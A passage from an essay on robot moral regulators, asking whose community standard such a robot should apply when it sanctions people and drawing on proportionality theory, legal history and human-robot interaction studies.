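# Whose Values a Robot Moral Regulator Should Enforce When Communities Differ

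## What a robot moral regulator does and what a standard of punishment contains

A robot moral regulator is a robot or other automated system that sanctions people for violating norms. A sanction is any response that expresses disapproval or imposes a burden, from a quiet remark to the loss of access to a building. *Humans’ Assessment of Robots as Moral Regulators* (Kim and Phillips, 2021) uses the term for machines that step in when one person wrongs another. The paper considers a robot judge that would establish the facts, decide the case and set the sentence in a courtroom, and a robot that would work alongside people in everyday life and reprimand one of them.

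Communities do not all agree on which response fits which wrong, so someone must choose whose standard the robot applies. Its designers can follow the standard of the community concerned, apply one standard everywhere, or set universal limits and let communities vary within them. That choice is hard to argue about without knowing what a standard contains, because two communities can share much of one and still want the robot to do different things.

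Suppose a residence for international students keeps a robot in its common room to answer questions and book laundry slots. With a dozen people present, the robot hears one resident insult another. It could say nothing, speak to the offender privately later, rebuke him immediately in front of everyone, or report him to the residence office. If the office has given it control of the door locks, it could also suspend his access to the common rooms. The residents come from twenty countries and would probably not all choose the same response. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) starts from a similar case, in which one member of a team insults another and people might expect the team's robot to call out the insult.

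### What machines do now

Most of the robots that researchers have tested as regulators use words. Kim and Phillips summarise a 2015 experiment by Jung, Martelaro and Hinds in which a robot rebuked a team member for making an offensive comment to another. On Kim and Phillips's reading, the rebuke could stop the conflict from getting worse. In a 2019 experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams, a robot answered a person's unethical request. Participants judged the answer harsh when it threatened the person's public image more than the request deserved.

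In *What Happens When Robots Punish*, Jois and Wagner (2021) tested physical as well as verbal punishment. Forty participants wore a plywood exoskeleton while doing a timed task of sorting coloured chips. When someone put a chip in the wrong container or sorted too slowly, a recorded voice ordered them to stop for ten seconds, and in one of the two rounds the exoskeleton also locked their arms. The robot triggered the punishment for half the participants, and the experimenter triggered it with a button for the other half. Participants could ignore the order to stop, and they complied fully in 21 of 40 rounds with the robot and 30 of 40 with the experimenter. The sensors misread roughly one chip in forty, so the system sometimes punished people for mistakes they had not made. A robot in a common room would also make this kind of error, and it would have the harder task of classifying insults.

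The clearest examples outside the laboratory are at Chinese road junctions. The Standard's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 15 robots that the firm SUPCON Information has deployed in Hangzhou since May 2026. They recognise riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, and they issue a polite spoken warning. SUPCON claims that the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing have fallen by over 40%, but Reuters could not verify the figures. Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) quotes a similar robot in the city of Wuhu telling a cyclist, "For your safety, please ride bicycles in the non-motorized lane." A spoken warning like this is about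 the mildest possible sanction. In Hangzhou, human officers handle anything heavier, according to Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

Online platforms sanction people on a far larger scale, without a physical robot. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission's public database held 3.8 billion such statements from 367 platforms for the six months to early September 2026, and software alone made 43% of the decisions. The most common restrictions were disabling access to content and removing it. Many of these restrictions have little to do with morals, since prohibited products and missing consumer information are among the most reported violations. Platforms reversed almost 50 million content moderation decisions in two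 years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

In the courts, machines advise the people who decide. Lagonsin (2026), in *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers*, describes a product that helps Australian lawyers find comparable cases, assess sentencing ranges and draft submissions on sentence. Two large California courts are testing an AI clerk that drafts orders and research memos. Judges have used it mainly in civil cases, but CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test it in the criminal division. Such tools don't punish anyone, but they can bring into the courtroom whatever standard is embodied in the past cases they contain. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that people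 often discuss and govern these tools as a single category, although they differ widely in how much they influence human judgment.

A robot that hears an insult, judges how bad it was and picks a matching sanction is still a proposal. It would need what Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, call a norm capacity, the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. It would have to activate the right norm in each context and continually update the whole set. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) adds that a robot that imposes sanctions must detect violations by comparing the cues in a situation with what the norms lead it to expect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) considers letting machines sanction humans lightly, for instance with a downvote, but only under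 a governance structure that decides what deserves a sanction. Without one, a government could order every language model to correct impolite speech across a whole population.

### Authority and the power to punish

*Castigation by Robot* (2022), a book chapter from Pennsylvania State University, argues that if robots are to hold positions of authority over people, they must be able to punish those who violate norms. Engineers are developing autonomous robots for tasks that may give them such authority, and positions of authority often require the ability to punish because the holder has to maintain society's norms. The chapter then considers which punishments a robot may administer, starting from a consequence-based approach.

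The argument is conditional, so a reader who thinks that no robot should hold authority over people can accept all of it and conclude that no robot should punish. The "often" in its premise also doesn't justify the "must" in its conclusion. The Hangzhou robots direct traffic and correct riders using only spoken warnings, which they can do because police officers back them up. The residence could divide the work in the same way, with the robot limited to remarks while the warden handles reports and suspensions. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that whoever puts a robot in charge of a shared space has to decide who responds to violations there, and that the robot will sometimes be the only one present.

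Jois and Wagner point out that punishment requires social authority to work, and that communities often scorn those who punish. If authority requires the power to punish, and punishing requires authority that people already recognise, a newly installed robot starts with neither. Kim and Phillips discuss this in terms of legitimacy, which here means people's belief that the regulator is entitled to judge and sanction, whether or not it actually is. They doubt that people will grant a robot as much legitimacy as a human, and they think it would have to earn legitimacy by punishing fairly.

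### Proportionality

Kim and Phillips base their account of fair punishment on retributive theory, the family of views on which wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they did. Its central principle is proportionality, which means that the severity of a sanction should match the seriousness of the violation. A regulator punishes too little if it responds to a vicious racial slur with only a quiet reminder, and too much if it locks someone out for a week over a sarcastic remark.

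People do not always think that punishing too little is as bad as punishing too much. Kim and Phillips cite a 1997 study by Wagstaff and Preece, in which participants had to choose between a punishment that was too weak and one that was too strong by the same amount. Participants split about evenly for mild violations but leaned towards the stronger punishment for severe ones. Berman (2020) observes that philosophers seem to agree on proportionality but disagree about whether a lenient punishment can be objectionably disproportionate at all.

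In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, Andrew von Hirsch argues that punishment should be as severe as the offence is serious because punishing someone is a way of blaming them. A fine and a tax both take money, but only the fine expresses disapproval, and its severity conveys how much blame the offender deserves. Suppose two people commit equally serious offences and a court gives the second a longer sentence because he seems more likely to offend again. The longer sentence may prevent crime, but it also wrongly treats him as more to blame than the first. People blame each other in ordinary life as well as in court, so the same reasoning applies to a robot's rebuke, which consists almost entirely of blame and deprives the person of very little.

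Von Hirsch then distinguishes two senses of "proportionate." Ordinal proportionality concerns the ranking of sanctions. More serious violations should receive more severe sanctions, and equally serious violations should receive equally severe ones. Cardinal proportionality concerns the absolute severity of the whole scale. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which is disproportionate in the cardinal sense even if every worse crime brings a longer term.

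A little notation makes the difference exact. Let s(v) be the seriousness of violation v, and p(v) the severity of the sanction for it. Ordinal proportionality requires that p(v) > p(w) whenever s(v) > s(w), and that p(v) = p(w) whenever s(v) = s(w). Double every sanction and both conditions still hold. Halve them all and they hold again. The ranking alone therefore cannot tell a regulator how harsh to be, and two communities can rank wrongs identically while living under very different scales. Here are two imaginary student houses:

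| Violation | Response in House A | Response in House B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dirty dishes in the shared sink | None | Public rebuke |
| Playing loud music at three in the morning | Private word | Report to the office |
| Insulting another resident in public | Public rebuke | Suspension from the common rooms |

The residents of both houses agree on which wrong is most serious and which is least. A robot that learned its responses in House A and then moved to House B would rank every wrong correctly, but the residents of House B would find all its responses too lenient.

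Theory can settle which house has the right scale only within limits. Von Hirsch holds that the blame a penalty expresses is partly a convention, so raising or lowering all penalties together may change only the convention. But justice requires more than ranking punishments correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* points out that a system whose punishments run from a $1 fine to a $100 fine would pass the ordinal test, and so would one that runs from 40 to 60 years in prison, whatever the crimes. It would be wrong to fine someone $100 for murder or imprison them for 40 years for littering.

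The solution it describes is to fix a few anchor points within broad acceptable bands (heavy penalties for grave wrongs, light ones for minor wrongs) and let the ordinal ranking fill in the rest. The resulting scale is valid only in the jurisdiction that chose the anchors. Parsimony, the principle that punishment should inflict as little suffering as its purposes allow, favors setting the anchors low. So does von Hirsch's own argument that as penalties rise, the system relies more on threat and less on moral appeal. Berman's survey also gives reason for caution, because some theorists deny that anyone can make cardinal judgments at all. If one accepts the anchored scale, a community can choose, within limits, how harsh its regulator should be.

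### The five parts of a punishment standard

A punishment standard is a community's shared view of five things: what counts as a violation, how serious it is, what form the sanction should take, how severe it should be, and who should impose it. The residents could disagree about any of these. The robot's reference community is the one whose standard it applies. A standard can look firmer from outside than it is, because most members may privately reject a norm while believing that most others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

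Communities may disagree about whether a violation took place. Two old friends may call each other names out of affection, while a bystander from elsewhere hears abuse. A remark about another resident's family or religion may sound harmless to most of the room, while a few people recognize it as a violation. The robot has to compare the remark with what the norms lead it to expect, and it cannot do that until somebody has decided whose norms to use.

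Residents who agree that a remark was an insult may still disagree about how serious it was. Von Hirsch gives seriousness two main elements: the harm done or risked, and the culpability of the person who did it. A student who blurts out a slur without grasping its force may do more harm, but be less culpable, than one who carefully picks a mild phrase in order to humiliate. Retributive theory has no agreed formula for combining the two elements. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty by asking whether negligently destroying a city is worse than intentionally wounding one policeman. People also disagree about whether prior conduct should matter. Von Hirsch would go somewhat easier on a first offence, as a concession to human frailty, while some other retributivists would ignore the record.

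House A and House B disagree about severity of scale. Residents can agree that the insult was the worst thing anyone did that week and still disagree about whether it calls for a reprimand or a locked door.

Proportionality concerns the severity of a sanction and gives little guidance on its form. When two penalties short of prison are about equally severe, von Hirsch lets other considerations decide between them. But the form may matter most to the residents. Some would far rather lose the common room for a week than have a machine correct them in front of their friends, while others would mind the lockout more. Von Hirsch proposes to measure severity by how a penalty typically affects a person's quality of life, which works well enough unless people who live together have different ideas of what is typical. His account of blame gives some guidance on form. Censure should address the offender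 as someone who can feel remorse or explain why the act was not wrong. A conversation might do this, but a lock that silently stops opening does not.

Finally, a standard of punishment specifies who may impose the sanction. Metanorms are norms about how violations of other norms should be answered and by whom, and they can rule out a sanction that everyone considers deserved. One resident thinks that only the person insulted may respond. Another expects an older student from the offender's own country to take him aside, and a third wants the warden to handle it. Any of them might accept a rebuke from a person but reject the same words from the robot. Having the robot report to the office raises a further objection, because a machine in the living room would then be informing on residents.

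This last part makes the others hard to infer from behaviour. A group that wants the robot to stay silent may think the insult is trivial, or may think it is serious but that friends should deal with it. A designer who looked only at which option the residents preferred could not tell these opposite views of the insult apart.

### How Kim and Phillips's robot would learn what fits

Kim and Phillips propose a conceptual framework, with a set of hypotheses, for how a robot could adjust to the group it is in. They did not run an experiment or build a robot.

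When one person violates a norm at another's expense, the robot estimates how severe the violation is and imposes a punishment of matching intensity. It then asks third-party raters, who are neither the offender nor the victim, whether the punishment was too weak, just right or too strong. It uses their answers to update what Kim and Phillips call its proportionality estimation system, which it then applies to the next violation. They regard this feedback as critical because norms such as cooperation can change over time, and differently in different groups, so a punishment that seems fitting to one group may not seem so to another.

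They give no formula for the update, but a simple one shows how it could work. Suppose the robot's options in the residence run from 0 (say nothing) through 1 (private word), 2 (public rebuke) and 3 (report) to 4 (suspension), and m is its current estimate of the fitting response to a public insult. Each "too weak" rating counts as +1, each "just right" as 0 and each "too strong" as −1. The new estimate is m + k × (the average rating), where k sets how fast the robot learns. If the robot starts at 2, it rebukes the offender publicly. Six of ten raters call this too strong, three call it just right and one calls it too weak, so the average is −0.5. With k = 2, the estimate drops from 2 to 1, and the next person who insults someone publicly gets a private word, even though four of the ten raters did not find the public rebuke too strong.

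In this version, the robot has a single dial for matching the residents' five-part standard. A rater who answers "too strong" may mean that the remark was a joke, that the whole scale is too harsh, that the robot shouldn't have responded in front of that audience, or that a robot shouldn't speak up at all. The robot turns the dial down in every case, even when the rater doesn't object to the severity.

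Kim and Phillips also write, in passing, that the proper punishment would differ depending on the group to which the transgressor belongs. This makes the offender's group the community whose standard counts. They do not say that the raters must come from that group, and in the residence most would not. The offender may come from one country, his victim from another, and the witnesses from eight more.

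They hypothesize that participants would find a robot's punishment fairer when it is proportionate than when it is disproportionate. For severe violations, they expect over-punishment to seem fairer than under-punishment, and for mild violations they expect no significant difference, in line with what Wagstaff and Preece found for punishment among humans. Their remaining hypothesis is that after seeing a robot punish proportionately many times, people would come to regard it as a legitimate regulator and become more willing to comply with it.

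Kim and Phillips acknowledge that their framework does not guarantee unbiased raters. They also restrict it to cases with a clear offender and a clear victim. If the second resident had answered the insult with a worse one before the robot could speak, the framework could not be used to determine how the robot should respond, or to whom.

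## The case for using the standard of the community concerned

The simplest answer to whose standard a robot should enforce is the standard of the community concerned. Its supporters can start from what a norm is. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. They write this as

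N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D shows whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the action, f how strongly people demand compliance, and P how far they actually comply. Nobody can fill in f or P without first choosing S. "Insulting people in public is prohibited" is therefore an incomplete sentence until someone adds among whom, and a robot without a reference community has no norm to enforce.

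This conclusion is limited because the definition describes social norms, and a slur may wrong the person it targets even where nobody objects to slurs. Someone who favours one standard everywhere can accept the definition and still argue that the robot should enforce what is right, whatever the locals demand of each other. But the definition does rule out a neutral starting set of norms, so a designer who tries to give the robot simple good manners will give it the manners of a particular community, probably his own.

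The experiments in the same paper support sensitivity to context more than sensitivity to community, since neither compared one community with another. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people photographs of everyday settings, such as a library and a restaurant, and gave them a minute to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight settings. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one setting, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. When another 100 people judged ready-made lists, over 90% accepted a setting's own prescriptions and about half accepted prescriptions from other settings. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions. A regulator mostly enforces prohibitions, and these carried over between settings better than prescriptions did, so the results give some reason to expect that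 a ban on insults will carry over too.

Malle's group nevertheless builds the community into the design from the start. Designers first decide where the robot will work and in what role, then find out which norms people there hold, and then refine the list with feedback from users. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) proposes that the robot update its estimates of these norms by observing and questioning community members. This work is mainly about the robot's own conduct. Teaching a robot not to insult residents doesn't teach it how to respond when one resident insults another. The paper's definition of a norm deliberately leaves out sanctions, because a community might maintain a norm without ever having to punish anyone. A designer who wants a regulator to apply local standards therefore has to ask about sanctions separately.

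Using the local standard also seems fairer, because it seems wrong to punish people under rules they had no way of knowing. Los Angeles once required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert was convicted after living there for years without registering. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court reversed her conviction because she had not known of the duty and nothing about living in a city would have prompted her to ask. Courts rarely accept ignorance of the law as an excuse, but legislatures at least publish statutes. Social norms seldom appear on signs, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that people state them aloud even less often. A newcomer to a house may therefore have no way to learn its norms except by breaking one.

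The remaining argument concerns what the offender understands. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that a court may try someone only if she can understand the charge as a charge of wrongdoing, knows that a conviction condemns her, and has some idea of what would count as an answer. Duff is writing about mental capacity, which a healthy adult from abroad has, but his reasoning also applies to a robot's rebuke. If people where the offender grew up rebuke trivial wrongs in private and serious ones in public, he will take a private rebuke from the robot to mean that his offence was trivial. This is a good reason to choose a form of sanction that the offender will understand. It is a weaker reason to let his community decide whether he did anything wrong, because someone can explain an unfamiliar rule to him in familiar words.

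### The offender's community, the place's, or the victim's

All of this assumes that only one community is concerned. Community A runs the student residence in the earlier example, and most of the residents belong to A. A visitor from community B comes to dinner and insults the family of a resident from community C in front of a dozen people. In B, remarks like his are ordinary table talk and nobody would respond. In A, somebody would take him aside afterwards. In C, a public insult calls for a public rebuke, because silence would suggest that everyone present agreed with it.

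Kim and Phillips tie the fair punishment to the transgressor's group, so their robot should say nothing. But it learns from the feedback of third parties, who Kim and Phillips hope will reduce the risk that its decisions simply reflect the victim's view or the offender's. At this dinner, the third parties are nearly all from A. After enough dinners, the robot would give everyone A's private word, including visitors from B. It would then be applying the standard of the place, even though the framework calls for the standard of the offender's community. To learn B's standard, it would need raters from B, and the visitor may be the only person from B in the building.

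The best argument for using the offender's standard is that he had no fair warning. The visitor behaved as people at home had taught him to behave, and nobody had told him that A's dinner table was different. But this argument no longer applies once he has been told, whether by a notice at the door, his host, or the robot after his first remark. Lack of warning also gives him only an excuse, which he can have under A's rules without B having any authority over the residence.

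The best argument for the place's standard is that the people who share a space have the authority to regulate it. Duff holds that being responsible means being answerable to someone, for something, within a shared practice. A university lecturer answers to her students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religion. A member of a religious community may have to answer to it even for private thoughts. In *Criminal Law, Civil Order and Public Wrongs*, Duff (2019) gives the example of cheating at golf, which is the business of the other club members because it affects what they do together, and may be nobody else's. The residents of A's house share meals, a kitchen and a common room, and an insult at dinner directly affects that shared life. The robot should leave the visitor alone if he is rude to his brother on the phone in the garden, because that doesn't directly affect what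 the residents share.

The visitor isn't a member of the household, but Duff's account still covers him. In a state, the criminal law mainly addresses citizens, and non-citizens are guests who are still bound by it. A guest has little reason to complain that the house has rules, but his hosts have duties too. Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, argues that anyone who calls another person to account must treat that person with respect, listen seriously to the answer, and be ready to answer in return. A robot that delivers a rebuke and leaves does none of this. If the visitor replies that a resident of A insulted him first, the warden will have to hear him out. Duff (2024) adds that a political community can keep its standing to prosecute people who have suffered serious social injustice only if it is ready to answer for its own part in that injustice. A residence that let its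 members mock guests from B all winter would likewise have weak standing to correct this visitor.

This argument has a gap when it comes to the heavier sanctions. Wringe, in *Punishing Non-Citizens*, accepts that treating foreigners as guests may justify calling them to account, but denies that it justifies making them suffer for what they did. On his reading, Duff defends harsh treatment of offenders as a way to restore relations between citizens, who owe each other recognition as equal authors of their laws. A guest has no such role, so the hosts may rebuke him but need some other justification for doing anything worse. This hardly matters for a dinner guest, since the hosts are unlikely to do more than ask him to leave. It matters much more for a lodger from B who has lived in the house for two years without a vote at the house meeting, because Wringe argues that forcing out a long-term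 resident may itself amount to punishment. The obvious remedy is to give the lodger a vote.

The argument for using the victim's standard is that it vindicates her. Long (2014), in *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents*, sets out Duff's view that we owe it to victims to show that we take the wrongs against them seriously, by sharing in the wrong and calling the wrongdoer to account. If the robot follows A's custom and speaks to the visitor in the corridor, the woman he insulted sees only that twelve people heard her family abused and carried on eating. She has a strong claim to a response that she can recognise as one. But the robot could give her that by telling her that it has spoken to him and why, without letting her community decide how harshly it treats him.

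The place therefore has the best claim to supply the standard, but anyone applying it should consider the facts that the other two arguments identify. What people in B taught the visitor affects how much he is to blame, and what his words mean to someone from C affects how much harm they did, so both affect how serious the insult was. Under A's standard, the robot would take him aside, explain why the remark was so wounding, and tell the woman that it had done so. If he makes the same remark next week, he can no longer say he didn't know, and he deserves a stronger response.

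### How the law has chosen

Legal systems have tried all three versions. In the early Middle Ages, much of western Europe had personal law, under which each person was subject to the law of their own people. Under the seventh-century code of the Ripuarian Franks, a Burgundian living in their territory answered in court according to the law of his birthplace and, if he lost, bore the penalty set by that law. The same code set the compensation for killing an outsider by the victim's origin, at 200 solidi for a Frank, 160 for a Burgundian and 100 for a Roman. In the ninth century, Bishop Agobard of Lyon complained that five people might walk or sit together and no two of them have the same law.

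Territorial law, under which everyone in a place answers to the same rules, later replaced this system for crime. Personal law has lasted longer in family matters. In India, religion still largely determines which marriage and inheritance rules apply to a person, while a single criminal code covers everyone. One likely reason is that people often marry and inherit within their own group, whereas a wrong can easily involve several groups, as the insult at dinner involved three.

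States still claim some jurisdiction by nationality. Under active personality, a state prosecutes its own citizens for what they do abroad, and under passive personality, it prosecutes foreigners for harming its citizens abroad. These principles correspond to the offender's and the victim's versions, and philosophers disagree about both. Chehtman (2008), in *The Right to Punish Municipal Offences Committed Abroad*, argues that the usual defences of the two principles either assume what they are meant to prove or amount to claiming that any state may punish such crimes anywhere. He prefers jurisdiction based on territory. Ferzan (2020), in *The Reach of the Realm*, questions whether the most attractive version of Duff's own political community would stop at its borders rather than follow its citizens wherever they go.

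Even if Ferzan is right that a community's authority over its members should reach further, the residence keeps its authority over its own dinner table, because two communities can both have a claim on the same person. The visitor's parents may well scold him when he gets home, but the robot has no reason to scold him on their behalf, or to stay silent just because they wouldn't.

Defendants in modern courts sometimes appeal to the standard of their own community through the cultural defence, the argument that a defendant's cultural background should excuse a crime or reduce the penalty. In New York in 1987, Dong Lu Chen, an immigrant from China, killed his wife with a hammer after learning that she had been unfaithful. An anthropologist testified about how a man in traditional Chinese society might react to adultery. The judge convicted Chen of manslaughter instead of murder and sentenced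 him to five years' probation. Critics pointed out that his wife was a Chinese immigrant too, and that the judge's reasoning gave her life less protection than the lives of other women in the city.

Defenders of such evidence reply that courts always ask what a defendant knew, intended and felt, and that it would be unfair to admit everyone's background except a foreigner's. They are right about knowledge, because a man who doesn't know that a gesture is obscene has not chosen to offend anyone. The Chen case went further. Chen knew that killing was wrong, and the testimony made his anger seem more understandable by appealing to what other men would have felt. A robot could safely treat ignorance as reducing blame until someone has explained the rule. It should leave arguments like Chen's to people, because a judge can spend days on evidence about a defendant's state of mind, while the robot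 at dinner has a few seconds.

### When the strictest community decides for everyone

American courts met a different difficulty in applying local standards online in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002). Congress had made it a crime to publish commercial material on the web that was available and harmful to minors, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Whether material was harmful depended partly on what the average person would think, "applying contemporary community standards." An appeals court blocked the law, reasoning that because web publishers could not then control where people read their pages, they would have to put anything that might offend "the most puritan of communities" behind an age check.

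Eight of the nine justices agreed that relying on community standards did not by itself make the law too broad. They sent the case back to the appeals court and left the ban on enforcement in place, but they disagreed sharply about the reasons. Justice Thomas thought that a publisher who sends material into a community must accept its standards, and can choose another medium if he doesn't like them. He also noted that the challengers had produced no exhibit whose legality depended on which community judged it. Justices O'Connor and Breyer preferred a national standard. Justice Kennedy replied that local juries would apply even a national standard differently. He worried about a publisher who wants to reach only his broad-minded neighbours but cannot keep out an eavesdropper from a more traditional town, whose taste would then govern the whole web. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, observed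 that community standards began as a way to protect speakers from the least tolerant people, and that they also let like-minded people settle together and live by their own rules. Online, he wrote, the standards also work against speakers.

The victim's version would recreate this problem at the dinner table. Under the place's version, a speaker needs to know only what sanction the local community thinks fitting for a remark. Under the victim's version, he has to consider everyone he might offend, so to be safe he must plan for the most severe sanction that any community represented in the room thinks fitting. Each newcomer from another community can raise that maximum but cannot lower it. In a residence with people from twenty countries, everybody would end up speaking by the rules of whichever country is most sensitive about the subject being discussed.

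The version that uses the place's standard avoids this problem in a building, where people know where they are and can look for another place if they dislike the rules. It helps online platforms much less, because a post can have an author in one country, a target in another and readers everywhere, with no place that they all share. Platforms can block a post in one country and leave it up in another, but they can't so easily suspend an account in only one country if the suspension is meant to blame the author for what he wrote.

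Kennedy also asked what the community standards were about, and anyone designing a local regulator should ask the same question. Communities may differ greatly about nudity but hardly at all about the worst pornography. Similarly, if they agree about slurs but disagree about sarcasm, the choice of reference community matters only for sarcasm.

### Objections to local standards

To apply the standard of the offender's or victim's community, the robot would have to determine which community that person belongs to. Loke (2019), in *Robot-Friendly Cities*, discusses robots that greet people in culturally appropriate ways, and observes that they would seem to need technology that can tell races or cultures apart. Mistakes are more serious in punishment than in greetings, because they cause injustice rather than some embarrassment. Guessing someone's origin from his face or accent to decide how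 to punish him is objectionable even when the guess is correct. The robot could ask people instead, but they would soon learn which answer brings the mildest response.

A robot that enforces the standard of the place it is in doesn't have to sort people by community. Loke suggests that robots might download different rules as they move from one area to another, which requires them to know only where they are. Much of the literature already favors this approach. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023), a critical review, quotes Wallach and Allen's claim that social robots must acquire "norms of the locale they find themselves in," and reports that many later authors have said similar things. To allow for honest ignorance, the robot would have to remember whether anyone had explained the rule to a person, but it wouldn't have to record the person's nationality.

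A related complaint is that two people would receive different penalties for the same act. Here is what would happen in A's residence if people from different communities made exactly the same remark:

| Who insults whom | Offender's standard | Place's standard | Victim's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from B insults someone from C | Nothing | Private word | Public rebuke |
| Someone from C insults someone from B | Public rebuke | Private word | Nothing |
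| Someone from A insults someone from C | Private word | Private word | Public rebuke |

If the first two remarks are an exchange between the same two people, the robot would punish only the person from C under the offender's standard and only the person from B under the victim's. Either result would be intolerable at a shared table. Under the place's standard, the robot would treat them alike. Rules that differ by role are easier to defend than rules that differ by where people come from. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that a robot watching a classroom might wrongly conclude that the teacher is breaking the students' rules. But the teacher's role explains why different rules apply to her, while coming from B doesn't explain why a visitor may insult people.

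If the robot enforces the standard of the place, it can still respond differently to the same remark from a student in A's residence and a student in the house across the road. A defender of local standards has to accept this, but can reply that each student had the chance to learn the rules of the house. Someone who still finds the difference unfair is in effect asking for one standard everywhere.

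People also belong to several communities at once. The visitor may be from B, a Catholic, a medical student and nineteen years old, and each of these groups may have its own views about insults. This is a problem for the offender's version, because someone has to decide which membership counts. Duff's account works better here, since the shared activity determines the community. A golfer answers to other golfers for cheating at golf, and someone at dinner answers to the people he is dining with. The account works less well when one community is part of another. The residence belongs to a university, which has its own code of conduct, in a city with its own laws. If the house meeting wants a public rebuke and the university's code requires staff to handle complaints in private, "follow the place" doesn't determine whether the house's or the university's standard applies.

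The hardest objection comes from the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, who argued in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that people who defend special rights for cultural groups tend to treat each group as a single unit and overlook differences of power within it. In her view, many cultures are greatly concerned with controlling women, and this control happens mainly at home, where outsiders rarely look. The people who speak for a group are often its older men, so a right given to the group can strengthen their control over its women and girls. As an example, she cited cultural defences in American criminal cases, where most of the victims were women or children from the defendant's own community.

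Under all three versions, the robot may enforce the views of a community's most powerful members. Suppose the older men of A dominate the house meeting and regard a senior resident's remarks about a younger woman's body as harmless teasing. A robot with A's standard will let the remarks pass. The victim's version might not help her either, because her community is also A, and its standard may be that a decent young woman pretends not to have heard. The robot would then enforce the views of the people she needs protection from, though this version is meant to take her side. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest trusting human communities to make up for the failings of some of the people who teach a robot its norms. That may work against a few pranksters, but it cannot work when the problem is the community's most influential members.

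Defenders of local standards can partly answer Okin's objection to letting the powerful speak for everyone by adopting a procedure that gives others a voice. Okin herself wanted women, and younger women in particular, to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights. The residence could collect everyone's views privately, check whether the women and the newest residents disagree with the rest, and let anyone take a complaint to someone outside the house. The resulting standard would have a better claim to be A's than whatever the older men announce at the meeting. But if A's members sincerely believe that younger women should have no say in such matters, the requirement to consult them has to come from outside A's standard. A defender of local standards who insists on that requirement has accepted at least one rule that every community must follow.

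## The case for one standard everywhere

A rule that women and newcomers must have a say, whatever their own community thinks, already applies to everybody. Some people would go much further and give every robot moral regulator one complete standard to use everywhere. They may hold either of two views. On the pooled view, designers combine everyone's judgments, so the standard depends on what people think. On the principled view, designers derive the standard from moral argument or human rights, and it stays the same even if most people reject it. If most people came to believe that a slur against a despised minority deserved no response, a pooled regulator would eventually stop responding to it, while a principled one would keep responding.

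Both views share much of the case against local standards. One standard would give the student in A's residence and the student across the road the same sanction for the same remark, so neither could complain that the robot blames him more when he did nothing worse. A student who changes residence every September would also have to learn the rules only once, and someone who posts to readers in forty countries would no longer have to write to the strictest country's standard.

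A single standard also makes auditing easier. If a company runs the same robot in 500 residences, an inspector can stage the same insults in front of every robot and treat any difference in their responses as a fault. Under local standards, the inspector would have to check each robot against its own residence's rules, because a difference may just reflect the local norm. But a mistake in the common standard affects all 500 residences, and no residence has different rules that could help people notice it.

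A single standard could also protect people from communities that punish cruelly. Fissell (2020) points out that American local governments, down to the smallest village, can make conduct a crime and punish it with months in prison, although most people expect no more than a ticket for breaking a rule about lawns or yards. A common scale of punishments would deny a vindictive house meeting that power. But it would help only if whoever set the scale were more humane than the house meeting, because a harsh common scale would leave people no milder community to move to.

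### Federal sentencing as a precedent

The United States has tried something similar with human judges. For most of the country's history, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and appeals courts rarely interfered. Judge Marvin Frankel, a leading critic, called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to believe in the rule of law. In 1984, Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which give a range of months in prison for each combination of offence and offender. Congress required the guidelines to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

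The law still requires judges to avoid "unwarranted" disparities between similar defendants, but people disagree about which disparities are unwarranted. That was the issue in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Cavera* (2008). Gerard Cavera supplied sixteen guns in Florida to buyers who were taking them to New York City. The guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months in prison, but Judge Sifton gave him 24. Sifton reasoned that smuggled guns can do more harm in a dense city than in the country as a whole, and that New York's strict gun laws make smuggling more profitable, so deterring it takes a heavier penalty. The guidelines are based on a national average and don't account for such local conditions. Sifton accepted that similar smugglers would now receive different sentences in different districts, but he thought real differences in the impact of their crimes warranted this.

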